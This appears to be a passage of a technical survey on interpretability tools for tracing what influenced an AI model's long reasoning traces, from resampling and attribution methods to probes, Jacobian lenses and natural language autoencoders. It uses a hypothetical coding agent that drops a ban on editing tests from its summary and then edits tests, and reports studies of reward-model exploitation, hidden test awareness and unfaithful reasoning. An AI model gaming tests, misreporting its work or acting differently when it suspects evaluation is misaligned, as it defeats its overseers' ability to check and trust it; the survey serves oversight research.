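Some influences on a model's answer don't come from a single step that a researcher could remove. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

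They then transplanted the trace into a prompt without the hint. They copied only the first sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were included. If one false statement had been decisive, the share should have jumped when that sentence was added. Some rise was inevitable because the last sentences of each trace nearly state the answer, but it didn't have to be gradual. The hint seems to have affected many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often across all the traces when the prompt included a hint.

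Du and colleagues did a similar experiment but left the hint in the prompt. They asked a small Qwen3 model for moral judgements on 100 anecdotes, and the hint was someone's opinion. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. Every rollout is exposed to the hint again, so the answer is often nearly certain before the first sentence, and no later step can change it much. This design shows when the outcome became predictable. The transplant experiment removes the hint, so it shows how much of the hint's influence had already passed into the text.

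Gradual change also occurs without hints. When the small Qwen3 model reasoned at length and reached a wrong answer, its chance of giving that answer increased gradually in 59% of cases. A single step accounted for at least half of the increase in only 24% of cases.

### Dividing the credit

Redundancy makes it even harder to identify the steps that mattered. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek et al., 2026) removed steps from mathematical traces one at a time, restoring a step if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it. Choosing the order with the model's gradients left 18 to 31% of the steps. Random order worked almost as well, leaving 22 to 33%. Different orders presumably leave different steps, so a trace may contain many small sets of steps that are each enough to reach the correct answer, rather than a single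 set of important steps.

A single turn in a conversation can also change the outcome. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 237 conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece and the model did worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced the model's replies, one at a time, with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's remaining messages. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, and two-thirds of these had several replies whose removal helped. On average, 58% of the replies in a conversation made no difference.

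These figures probably overstate the influence of single replies. Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some will have improved by luck. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 72% gave the same kind of result all three times. In replaying the conversations, they also assumed that the user would have sent the same messages after a different reply.

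Comparing a rerun with the wrong baseline can give credit to a step that does nothing. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a chain of four steps. Steps 1 and 3 don't affect the outcome. Step 2 is a search that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 is a tool call that copies the search result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. Suppose both were 1 in the original run, so the outcome was 1. Rerunning the chain from step 2 gives an average outcome of 0.5, but so does rerunning it from step 1, because that reruns step 2 as well. If we compare these averages with the original outcome, steps 1 and 2 both appear to have changed it by 0.5, even though step 1 has no effect.

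Bogdan's and Du's teams avoid this by comparing the average outcome just before and just after each step. The four steps then score 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05. However, a step that comes out the same way every time it is resampled scores exactly zero, even if the outcome depends on it. This would happen to the tool call if it always copied the search result.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles the rerun problem by looking for the point of commitment, which Mahale describes as the last step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. It also uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide credit among steps that act together. In 60 simulated runs of Mahale's chain, the point of commitment was always the tool call, while Mahale's own measure identified the search in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the point of commitment shows where the outcome became inevitable, while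 the other measure shows which step made the difference.

The coding agent from the earlier example shows why an investigator might want both. It left the ban on editing tests out of its summary, then edited two tests. Reruns might show that it makes that edit nine times out of ten from the same summary, but hardly ever with the ban still in its context. In that case, the edit is the point of commitment, but most of the change in probability came from the summary. Blocking the edit would have prevented the damage in this run, but the next run with such a summary would probably edit the tests too.

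## How can influence be followed through the network over thousands of tokens?

Resampling can show that the coding agent's summary changed its next edit, but not how this happened inside the model. Attribution methods instead work on a single recorded run. They use the network's activations and weights to divide the credit for one output among earlier tokens, neurons or features.

Researchers designed most of these methods for single-token outputs, and long outputs cause two problems. The method has to run once for every output token, which can take hours. It also gives most of the credit to the model's own intermediate text, because an answer usually follows directly from the last lines of the trace. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a puzzle in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a value through a chain of variable assignments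 scattered in irrelevant text. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the trace's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant assignments ranked in the top tenth of prompt tokens fell from 26% to below 10%. These numbers come from only one example, so they mean little, but the direction is what one would expect.

### FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, handles a whole span of output in one pass. When an attention head passes information from token *j* to a later token *i*, it adds the vector $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the transformed activation of token *j*. Since $v_j$ is the same for every later token, the total contribution of *j* to a span *S* is

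$$Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

The software can therefore add up the weights first and process each long vector once per source token, not once per pair of tokens. It then compares the contribution with $Y_S$, the sum of the activations in the span:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\; \lVert Y_S \rVert_1 - \lVert Y_S - Z_{j \to S} \rVert_1\big),$$

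where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. Suppose the span's vector is (3, −2, 1), with a sum of 6. Removing a contribution of (2, −1, 0) leaves (1, −1, 1), with a sum of 3, so the score is 3. Removing a contribution of (−1, 0, 0) raises the sum to 7, which gives a score of zero. FlashTrace therefore can't show that a token worked against an output. It normalizes the scores in each layer and adds them up across layers.

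To follow influence back through the reasoning trace to the prompt, FlashTrace runs again with the trace as the target, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it received in the first pass. If the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the trace, and the second gives 40% of the trace's credit to the prompt, the prompt ends up with 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46%.

For an output of 5,000 tokens after a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a machine with five GPUs. The most efficient older method at this length, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. FlashTrace's advantage depends on a long output. On questions with a 4,096-token context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR 12.7, while AttnLRP, which passes credit backwards through the network by fixed rules, took 2.6. FlashTrace still performs an addition for every pair of source and target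 tokens, although Pan and colleagues describe its computation as linear in length. With activations of about 4,000 numbers, these additions would outnumber the vector operations twelve to one for a 50,000-token output.

### Does FlashTrace find the right tokens?

Pan and colleagues used two kinds of test. In the first, they knew which prompt tokens contained the evidence and counted how many ranked in the top tenth. On the variable puzzles, FlashTrace recovered 51 to 76% of them, compared with 17 to 25% for the best older method. In the second, they masked the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and measured how quickly the probability of the recorded response fell. They report the area under this curve as RISE, where lower is better. The differences in RISE were often small. On mathematics problems, for example, FlashTrace scored 0.348 and IFR scored 0.354.

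The large advantage in the first test disappeared when *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retested the methods on the same puzzles, allowing each to select 10 to 30% of the tokens. FlashTrace recovered 77% of the evidence on average, and IFR and AttnLRP each recovered 79%. On one type of puzzle with the original 10% limit, IFR recovered 81%, up from 14% in the first study. *DeltaTrace* ranked only tokens in the body of the passage, which kept instructions out of the top ranks and may explain much of the change. On 48 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, AttnLRP found all the supporting sentences in 42 cases and FlashTrace in 36.

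The second pass through the trace also changed the measured results little. On a set of multi-step questions, RISE was 0.127 without it, 0.128 with it, and 0.133 with three passes. Pan and colleagues nevertheless write that the second pass improves faithfulness significantly. Both tests use only the ranking of prompt tokens, and the extra pass seems to move credit back to the prompt without changing that ranking much. An investigator who only wants to know which part of the prompt mattered may not need the extra pass. Results may differ for other inputs, since *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that following credit through intermediate tokens improved faithfulness in models that reason about images.

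Summing over a span also loses detail. Pan and colleagues warn that opposite contributions could cancel out, that evidence spread over many tokens may not stand out, and that formatting tokens can get too much credit. They recommend treating FlashTrace's results as a rough guide to where the evidence is when it is spread out. A version that traces every reasoning token separately scored somewhat better (0.116) but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

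### Scores that add up

DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues' method, also shows which tokens made a response less likely. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence markers replace the tokens under study, with the same recorded response in both runs. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens.

An ordinary gradient, which measures how fast an output changes for a small change in input, is unreliable for such a large difference. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original run, and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. Gradients from the original run give an estimate of 0.6 × 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. DeltaTrace instead uses the average weight and average value from the two runs, which gives 0.4 × 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. It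 applies similar rules backwards through every operation to produce positive and negative token scores that add up to the measured difference.

DeltaTrace recovered 88% of the evidence in the variable puzzles. On mathematics, it reduced RISE to 0.232 from FlashTrace's 0.349 while taking about as long to run. It did worse than FlashTrace when the model had to look up eight items at once (0.429 against 0.352). Its memory use grows linearly with length, but the computation for attention grows quadratically.

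The individual shares can be wrong even when their total is correct. Splitting a joint effect equally is a convention, and a passage of end-of-sequence markers is unlike anything the model normally reads. Like AttriCoT, both methods keep the response fixed, so neither can replace resampling.

### From a correct answer to individual neurons

An investigator may want to explain why a run succeeded rather than why it contained certain words. Correctness has no usable gradient, because the model samples whole tokens and the checker returns only 0 or 1. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with policy gradients, a standard tool for training models by trial and error. Its method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), uses these gradients to score neurons or SAE features, without changing any weights.

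The model answers the same question several times. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across runs. If one of four runs is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct run has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. The software also rescales these values. For each token, IPG computes how a small change in a neuron's activation would affect the token's log-probability, then multiplies the result by the run's advantage. A neuron scores highly if it made the tokens of correct runs more likely and those of incorrect runs less likely.

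Because a gradient describes only small changes, IPG averages it while scaling the activations from zero to their actual values. With a baseline of zero, the score of component *i* is

$$\text{IPG}(i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,i} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \alpha h_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\, A_t\right] d\alpha,$$

where $h_{t,i}$ is the component's activation at token *t*, $\pi$ the model's probability for the token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and $A_t$ the advantage. The expectation is an average over sampled runs. Li and colleagues then average the scores over many questions. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses the same kind of averaged gradient to score the tokens of a trace by their influence on the final answer, and pools the scores by segment.

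Li and colleagues tested the top-ranked features by setting them to zero in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, compared with 59.8% after removing random features. On AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8, a slightly smaller drop than with random features. The features evidently matter for solving mathematics problems, but it is less clear that they are specific to reasoning, because AlpacaEval also differs from MATH-500 in subject and its starting score was too low to fall much.

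Amplifying the features raised accuracy much less than removing them lowered it. MATH-500 accuracy rose to 66.0%, and accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 82.4% to 84.8%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the model solved six instead of three, but amplifying random neurons raised the number to five. In another test, Li and colleagues took neurons they had identified in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and amplified them in a reasoning model, whose MATH-500 accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.8%.

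The researchers also compared IPG with direct ablation, which sets groups of neurons to zero and measures the effect. About 30% of the neurons that IPG ranked highest were also in ablation's top group, compared with at most 9% for other attribution methods and 6% for random choice. IPG is the best of these approximations, but most of its top-ranked neurons still differ from ablation's. It also can't identify the decisive step, because when only the final answer earns a reward, every token in a run gets the same advantage. The runs were also short, averaging about 320 tokens on the grade-school problems.

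### One graph for one token

Attribution graphs give a more detailed account of a single prediction. To build one, researchers replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that reproduce a block's output from a few active features. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, and the candidates for the next token. An edge from feature *s* to node *t* has the weight

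$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ its linear effect on the target. To make the effects linear, the software holds the attention weights at the values from the original run.

A graph therefore applies to one input and one next token. Once the model writes that token, the context changes, new features become active, and explaining the following token requires a new graph. A trace of 8,000 tokens would need 8,000 graphs, which together cover 32 million token positions. Frozen attention is a particular drawback for long traces, because a graph may show that a feature at token 40 affected one at token 3,000 but not why the model attended to token 40.

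In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by tracing only selected tokens in each sentence. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, first discards tokens the model had little uncertainty about. To choose among the remaining tokens, it replaces each one with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. It then builds one graph per sentence that ends at the last selected token and includes only features at the selected positions.

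A neural network compresses each graph into a vector, which is the sentence's "internal" representation. The "external" representation is the average activation of the sentence's tokens at one layer, after a learned conversion. For each type of representation, CIE-Scorer builds a network that links the sentences based on their order and similarity. It flags the trace as unfaithful if the distance between the two networks exceeds a threshold.

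On four datasets of traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CIE-Scorer was right 69 to 78% of the time, compared with 53 to 74% for a language model that judged the text with a detailed rubric. CRV, an earlier method that traces all tokens, ran out of memory on two of the datasets on an 80-gigabyte GPU. CIE-Scorer used about half as much memory as CRV and traced less than 40% as many tokens. It transferred well between some subjects but poorly to and from mathematics, where its score was usually less than half that of a detector trained on the target subject.

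CIE-Scorer may have learned to predict human judgements of the text with the help of internal data, so these results don't establish that it compares what a model writes with what it computes. Both representations come from the model's activations, and training makes them less similar for traces labelled unfaithful. Human annotators assigned the labels by looking for visible signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer already chosen. To show that the detector compares the text with the computation, the researchers would need traces whose true cause they had planted themselves.

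### Pruning attention

Researchers can follow information over longer distances by discarding most attention links before looking at any. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) divides a text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block, the algorithm splits the text into *k* stretches, then repeatedly halves each stretch and keeps the *k* halves that best match the block, until only single blocks remain. For a text of 10,000 tokens, or 313 blocks, this takes about six rounds if *k* is 5. Running time grows only slightly faster than the text's length, and memory use grows in proportion to it. Rosser and colleagues then look for the smallest *k* at which the model still produces the same next two tokens.

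On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, this removed 97 to 99% of the links. In texts of up to 20,000 tokens where the model had to find one hidden fact, it removed 90 to 96%. Rosser and colleagues also compared a setting where the model barely succeeded with one where it failed, and subtracted one set of links from the other to isolate two routes from the fact to the output. They make no causal claims, and the method ignores feed-forward blocks.

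Pruning to 1% still leaves about 500,000 links per head in a 10,000-token trace. Two matching tokens are also weak evidence that the remaining links are enough for the rest of the trace, although in the team's tests the model usually reproduced the full output after passing this threshold. Different heads concentrated on a few blocks in longer traces than in shorter ones, so a head identified in a short trace may not be the right one to follow in a long one.

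The algorithm evaluates each half by its first block, so it can discard a half in which the important text comes later. This is less likely when attention is clustered. *HISA* (2026) found such clusters in DeepSeek-V3.2, where heavily attended tokens often formed continuous passages, such as blocks of code, that stayed prominent across layers. But a single important word, such as "not" in an instruction, may fall outside these clusters.

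Another option is to train the model itself to use fewer links. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), at a context of 8,192 tokens, a small Llama model used about 0.4% of its attention links and retrieved hidden facts as accurately as before the training. Any explanation then applies to the retrained model, which may not work like the original. The paper calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

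### Where a fast approximation can mislead

FlashTrace might attribute the coding agent's edit in turn 4 to the line in the summary about two failing tests, but it could not attribute the edit to the missing ban on editing tests, because text that is absent from the context has no activations. DeltaTrace and attribution graphs have the same limitation. An investigator would have to suspect the omission first and then test it with reruns.

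Pan and colleagues suggest using FlashTrace to locate the relevant parts of an input and then studying the features there. This makes long inputs manageable, but any cause that FlashTrace misses will also be missing from the feature analysis. Deleting or patching the highest-ranked tokens can expose false positives. The investigator should also test some low-ranked tokens to estimate how much FlashTrace missed.

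| Method | What it attributes to what | Cost as length grows | Test of correctness | Longest text tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | A span of output to prompt tokens, through the trace | One vector operation per source token, plus an addition per pair of tokens | Known evidence; masking | 5,000 output tokens for speed, 4,096-token contexts for accuracy |
| DeltaTrace | A change in a response's log-probability to prompt tokens | Linear memory, quadratic attention arithmetic | Known evidence; masking | Mostly 1,024-token contexts, plus the response |
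| Integrated Policy Gradient | The success of sampled runs to neurons or features | Repeated backward passes through every run | Removing and amplifying components; overlap with direct ablation | About 320 tokens on average for grade-school problems |
| CIE-Scorer | One token per sentence to features at selected tokens | One graph per sentence, plus rewrites to select tokens | Human labels | Ordinary chains of thought from an 8-billion-parameter model |
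| Stream | Links between blocks of text (no causal attribution) | Slightly more than linear time, linear memory | Same next two tokens | 10,000-token traces, 20,000-token retrieval texts |

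## What can be read from the activations at each step?

FlashTrace may find the line in the summary that led to the coding agent's edit, but it doesn't show how the model represented the two failing tests, for example as mistaken or as an obstacle to finishing. Several tools turn an activation into something a person can read. They differ mainly in how much the researcher has to specify beforehand, from one exact property for a linear probe to little more than a layer and a token for a natural language autoencoder.

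### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples. In a simpler version, they average the activations that have the property ($\mu_+$) and those that lack it ($\mu_-$), and use the direction from one average to the other:

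$$w = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

The labels determine what the probe measures. For the coding agent, a researcher could have a language model read old transcripts and mark the turns that look like shortcuts, but a probe fitted to those labels learns what a reader would call a shortcut. The researcher could instead tell the agent to take shortcuts in half of the runs, but then the probe may learn to detect the instruction. Tokens from the same trace also resemble one another, so the test set should contain only problems that aren't in the training set.

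A probe scores single tokens, but researchers usually want a score for each step, so they have to pool the token scores. If a step has ten tokens, one scoring 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the mean is 0.18 and the maximum is 0.9. The mean suits a property that lasts for the whole step, while the maximum is better for one that appears at a single word. But the maximum tends to rise with the length of the step. If each token independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of ten-token steps will contain at least one, compared with 87% of 200-token steps. A fixed threshold on the maximum would therefore flag long steps mostly because of their length.

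### Sparse autoencoders on reasoning models

An SAE computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature and rebuilds the activation from the features' directions $d_i$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W h + c), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, and the second term keeps most features at zero.

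The texts used to train an SAE affect which features it learns. Aghzal and colleagues suspected that their choice of texts was why their SAE explained so little about the web agent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a clearer case. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. One invented bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models, and it did not reliably help an auditing agent find the cause of the behaviour. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on documents that described the biases.

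An SAE for a reasoning model should therefore probably be trained on that model's own traces. Its features still need to be labelled carefully. A feature that is most active at "Wait" may represent doubt or just the word, so a researcher needs to check whether it is also active when doubt is phrased differently and in sentences about waiting for a file to load.

Length is also a problem, because a trace of 50,000 tokens with 100 active features per token yields five million feature activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes turn-averaged SAEs, which average the activations over each turn. With these, the invented coding run would have five lists of features instead of thousands. Averaging presumably hides anything that lasts only a few tokens, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

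### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) needs neither labels nor a trained dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose we change the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ by a small amount $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, reaches later tokens. Its effect on the final layer at token $t'$ is approximately

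$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\, \delta.$$

The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the approximate change in the score of every word at $t'$.

A single Jacobian describes only one context. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over a thousand prompts, all positions in them and all later positions:

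$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\, t,\, t' \geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they apply this average in place of all the remaining layers and list the words with the highest scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step.

By averaging over contexts, the J-lens measures what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, and gives less weight to effects specific to one context. Suppose changing the activation along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten contexts. In each context it also raises a different second word by 3, such as "eight" where the context is a question about legs or "attic" where it is a description of a house. The second word ranks above "spider" in every context,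 but after averaging, "spider" still has a score of 1 and the other words have 0.3 each.

Researchers can apply the J-lens to every token of a long trace because they compute its matrix only once per layer, and each reading then takes two matrix multiplications. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and show only the next token in the last few.

The older logit lens skips $J_\ell$ and applies the unembedding directly. In an example from *J-Space* (2026), with Gemma 3-4B and a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the logit lens better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are old and tiny, so the result is weak evidence about Claude. Still,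 Gurnee and colleagues themselves found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, and anyone using the J-lens on a new model should check that it outperforms the logit lens there.

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has no single direction for a phrase of several tokens, such as "out-of-date test". An investigator might instead see "old", "test" and "wrong" and have to guess how they fit together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to phrases.

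The template lens (T-lens) scores an activation by its similarity to a template rather than by its effect. The template for a word is the average of the activations found just before that word. A high score means that the model's state resembles those in which it usually goes on to write the word. The average also reflects the kind of text in which the word occurs, so a template for "refund" may match any email to customer service.

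### From spiders to ants

A word in a J-lens reading may play no role in the computation, so Gurnee and colleagues tested many readings by intervening on the activations. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions. When they swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6.

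On 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to have used the middle step before it had the answer. This is some evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains part of the answer "8".

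They also compared the J-lens with directions found by averaging activations from prompts that implied each middle step, much as for a probe. They split each of these directions into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. They call the set of such sparse combinations the J-space. The J-lens part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they stopped the swap from changing the J-lens directions at later layers.

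Some processing does not depend on the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was shown a Spanish passage and asked to name an author who wrote in that language, it named García Márquez. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They acknowledge that a misaligned habit might likewise not show up in the J-lens if the model has practised it enough.

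On grade-school mathematics problems, removing the strongest J-space contents did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Writing down intermediate results apparently reduces the need to hold them internally. The J-space also holds little at once. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any point, and older ones dropped out. An investigator who reads the activations at turn 4 will therefore see what the model is currently working with but miss much of what it could still retrieve from its context.

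### Comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues modelled their account on the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which specialized brain processes work unconsciously and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They see close parallels with the theory in the J-space's small capacity, its availability for report and its role in deliberate reasoning.

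Dehaene and Naccache also point out differences between the brain and the model. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once, which they call ignition, and the first draft of the study had not tested for this. Gurnee's team later fed the model blends of two country names. The early layers represented the mixture roughly in proportion, but from the start of the workspace layers onward, the activations switched sharply between one country and the other. Another difference is that the brain keeps information in its workspace active through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer runs once from bottom to top for each token. They suggest that generating text partly makes up for this, because each new token can draw on the J-space contents of earlier ones. If so, writing a reasoning trace helps the model keep information active, and the trace also records that process.

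None of this settles whether Claude has experiences, but an investigator doesn't need to know that to use the J-lens. The intervention results support it as a tool whether or not the comparison with the brain holds.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces paragraphs instead of a list of words. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both to minimize the average error:

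$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h).$$

They trained the AR by ordinary regression. For the AV they used reinforcement learning, rewarding it for descriptions that the AR could turn back into something close to the original. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

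where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 is perfect.

The training objective doesn't require readable text, and without preparation the AV wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This initial training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The AV's tendency to describe an activation as a train of thought therefore comes at least partly from Opus.

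The researchers tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they knew some of the information the activation should contain. Scores rose with training, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests don't show that we can learn more from an NLA than from the text.

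Interventions provide better evidence. When asked to complete a couplet about a carrot, Opus 4.6 normally ended on "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the preceding line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the AR to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, although some results were garbled. Agents equipped with an NLA could also identify the root cause of the behavior in the model trained to exploit reward models, without access to the training data.

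An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 50,000-token trace would take 25 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens, so investigators of long incidents have to choose which tokens to describe.

| Tool | What the researcher chooses beforehand | What comes out | Work per activation |
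|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One property and labelled examples | One score | One weighted sum |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training texts and dictionary size | A few active features, which need labels | Two matrix multiplications |
| Jacobian lens | A general set of prompts to average over | A ranked list of vocabulary tokens | Two matrix multiplications |
| Template lens | The words to look for | One similarity score per word | One comparison per word |
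| Natural language autoencoder | Training texts and a layer | A few short paragraphs | About 500 generated tokens |

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without mentioning it in writing. They had the NLA describe 50 random tokens from each transcript, and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found test awareness in any description. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Claude Mythos Preview also seemed to suspect tests more often than it mentioned them.

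Nobody can check such a result against the model's true belief, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several differences were within the noise.

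These changes are more informative than the rates themselves. A transcript is flagged if any one of 50 tokens is, so a false alarm on 0.1% of tokens would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. Taking the maximum of a probe's scores has the same problem. As a control, the researchers used 50 ordinary coding sessions, and two were flagged, both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence.

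The method also missed awareness that the model stated outright. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Random sampling explains part of this gap, because the suspicion filled only a small part of a long response. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to the words in which the model voiced it.

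### Good reconstruction, false descriptions

NLAs also confabulate, producing false statements that sound plausible. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more often true when they described a text's broad theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Reconstruction improved over training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same.

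A false detail can help with reconstruction. For example, a false mention of a Korean chronicle moves the AR's output towards activations about Korean history, roughly where the original was. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, removing true ones harmed reconstruction most, but removing false ones related to the topic harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. The training objective therefore rewards some of the errors that would mislead an investigator.

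The two models could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they found little sign of a code.

A description can also reach an FVE of 0.8 and leave out the part of the activation that affected the decision. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations, yet silent reasoning depended heavily on it. The AV may add things that the activation doesn't contain, because it is a capable language model and can infer them. If an activation indicates a company, an affair and a threat of shutdown, the AV could easily guess "this may be a test" even if the original model hadn't.

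### Kinds of reasoning step

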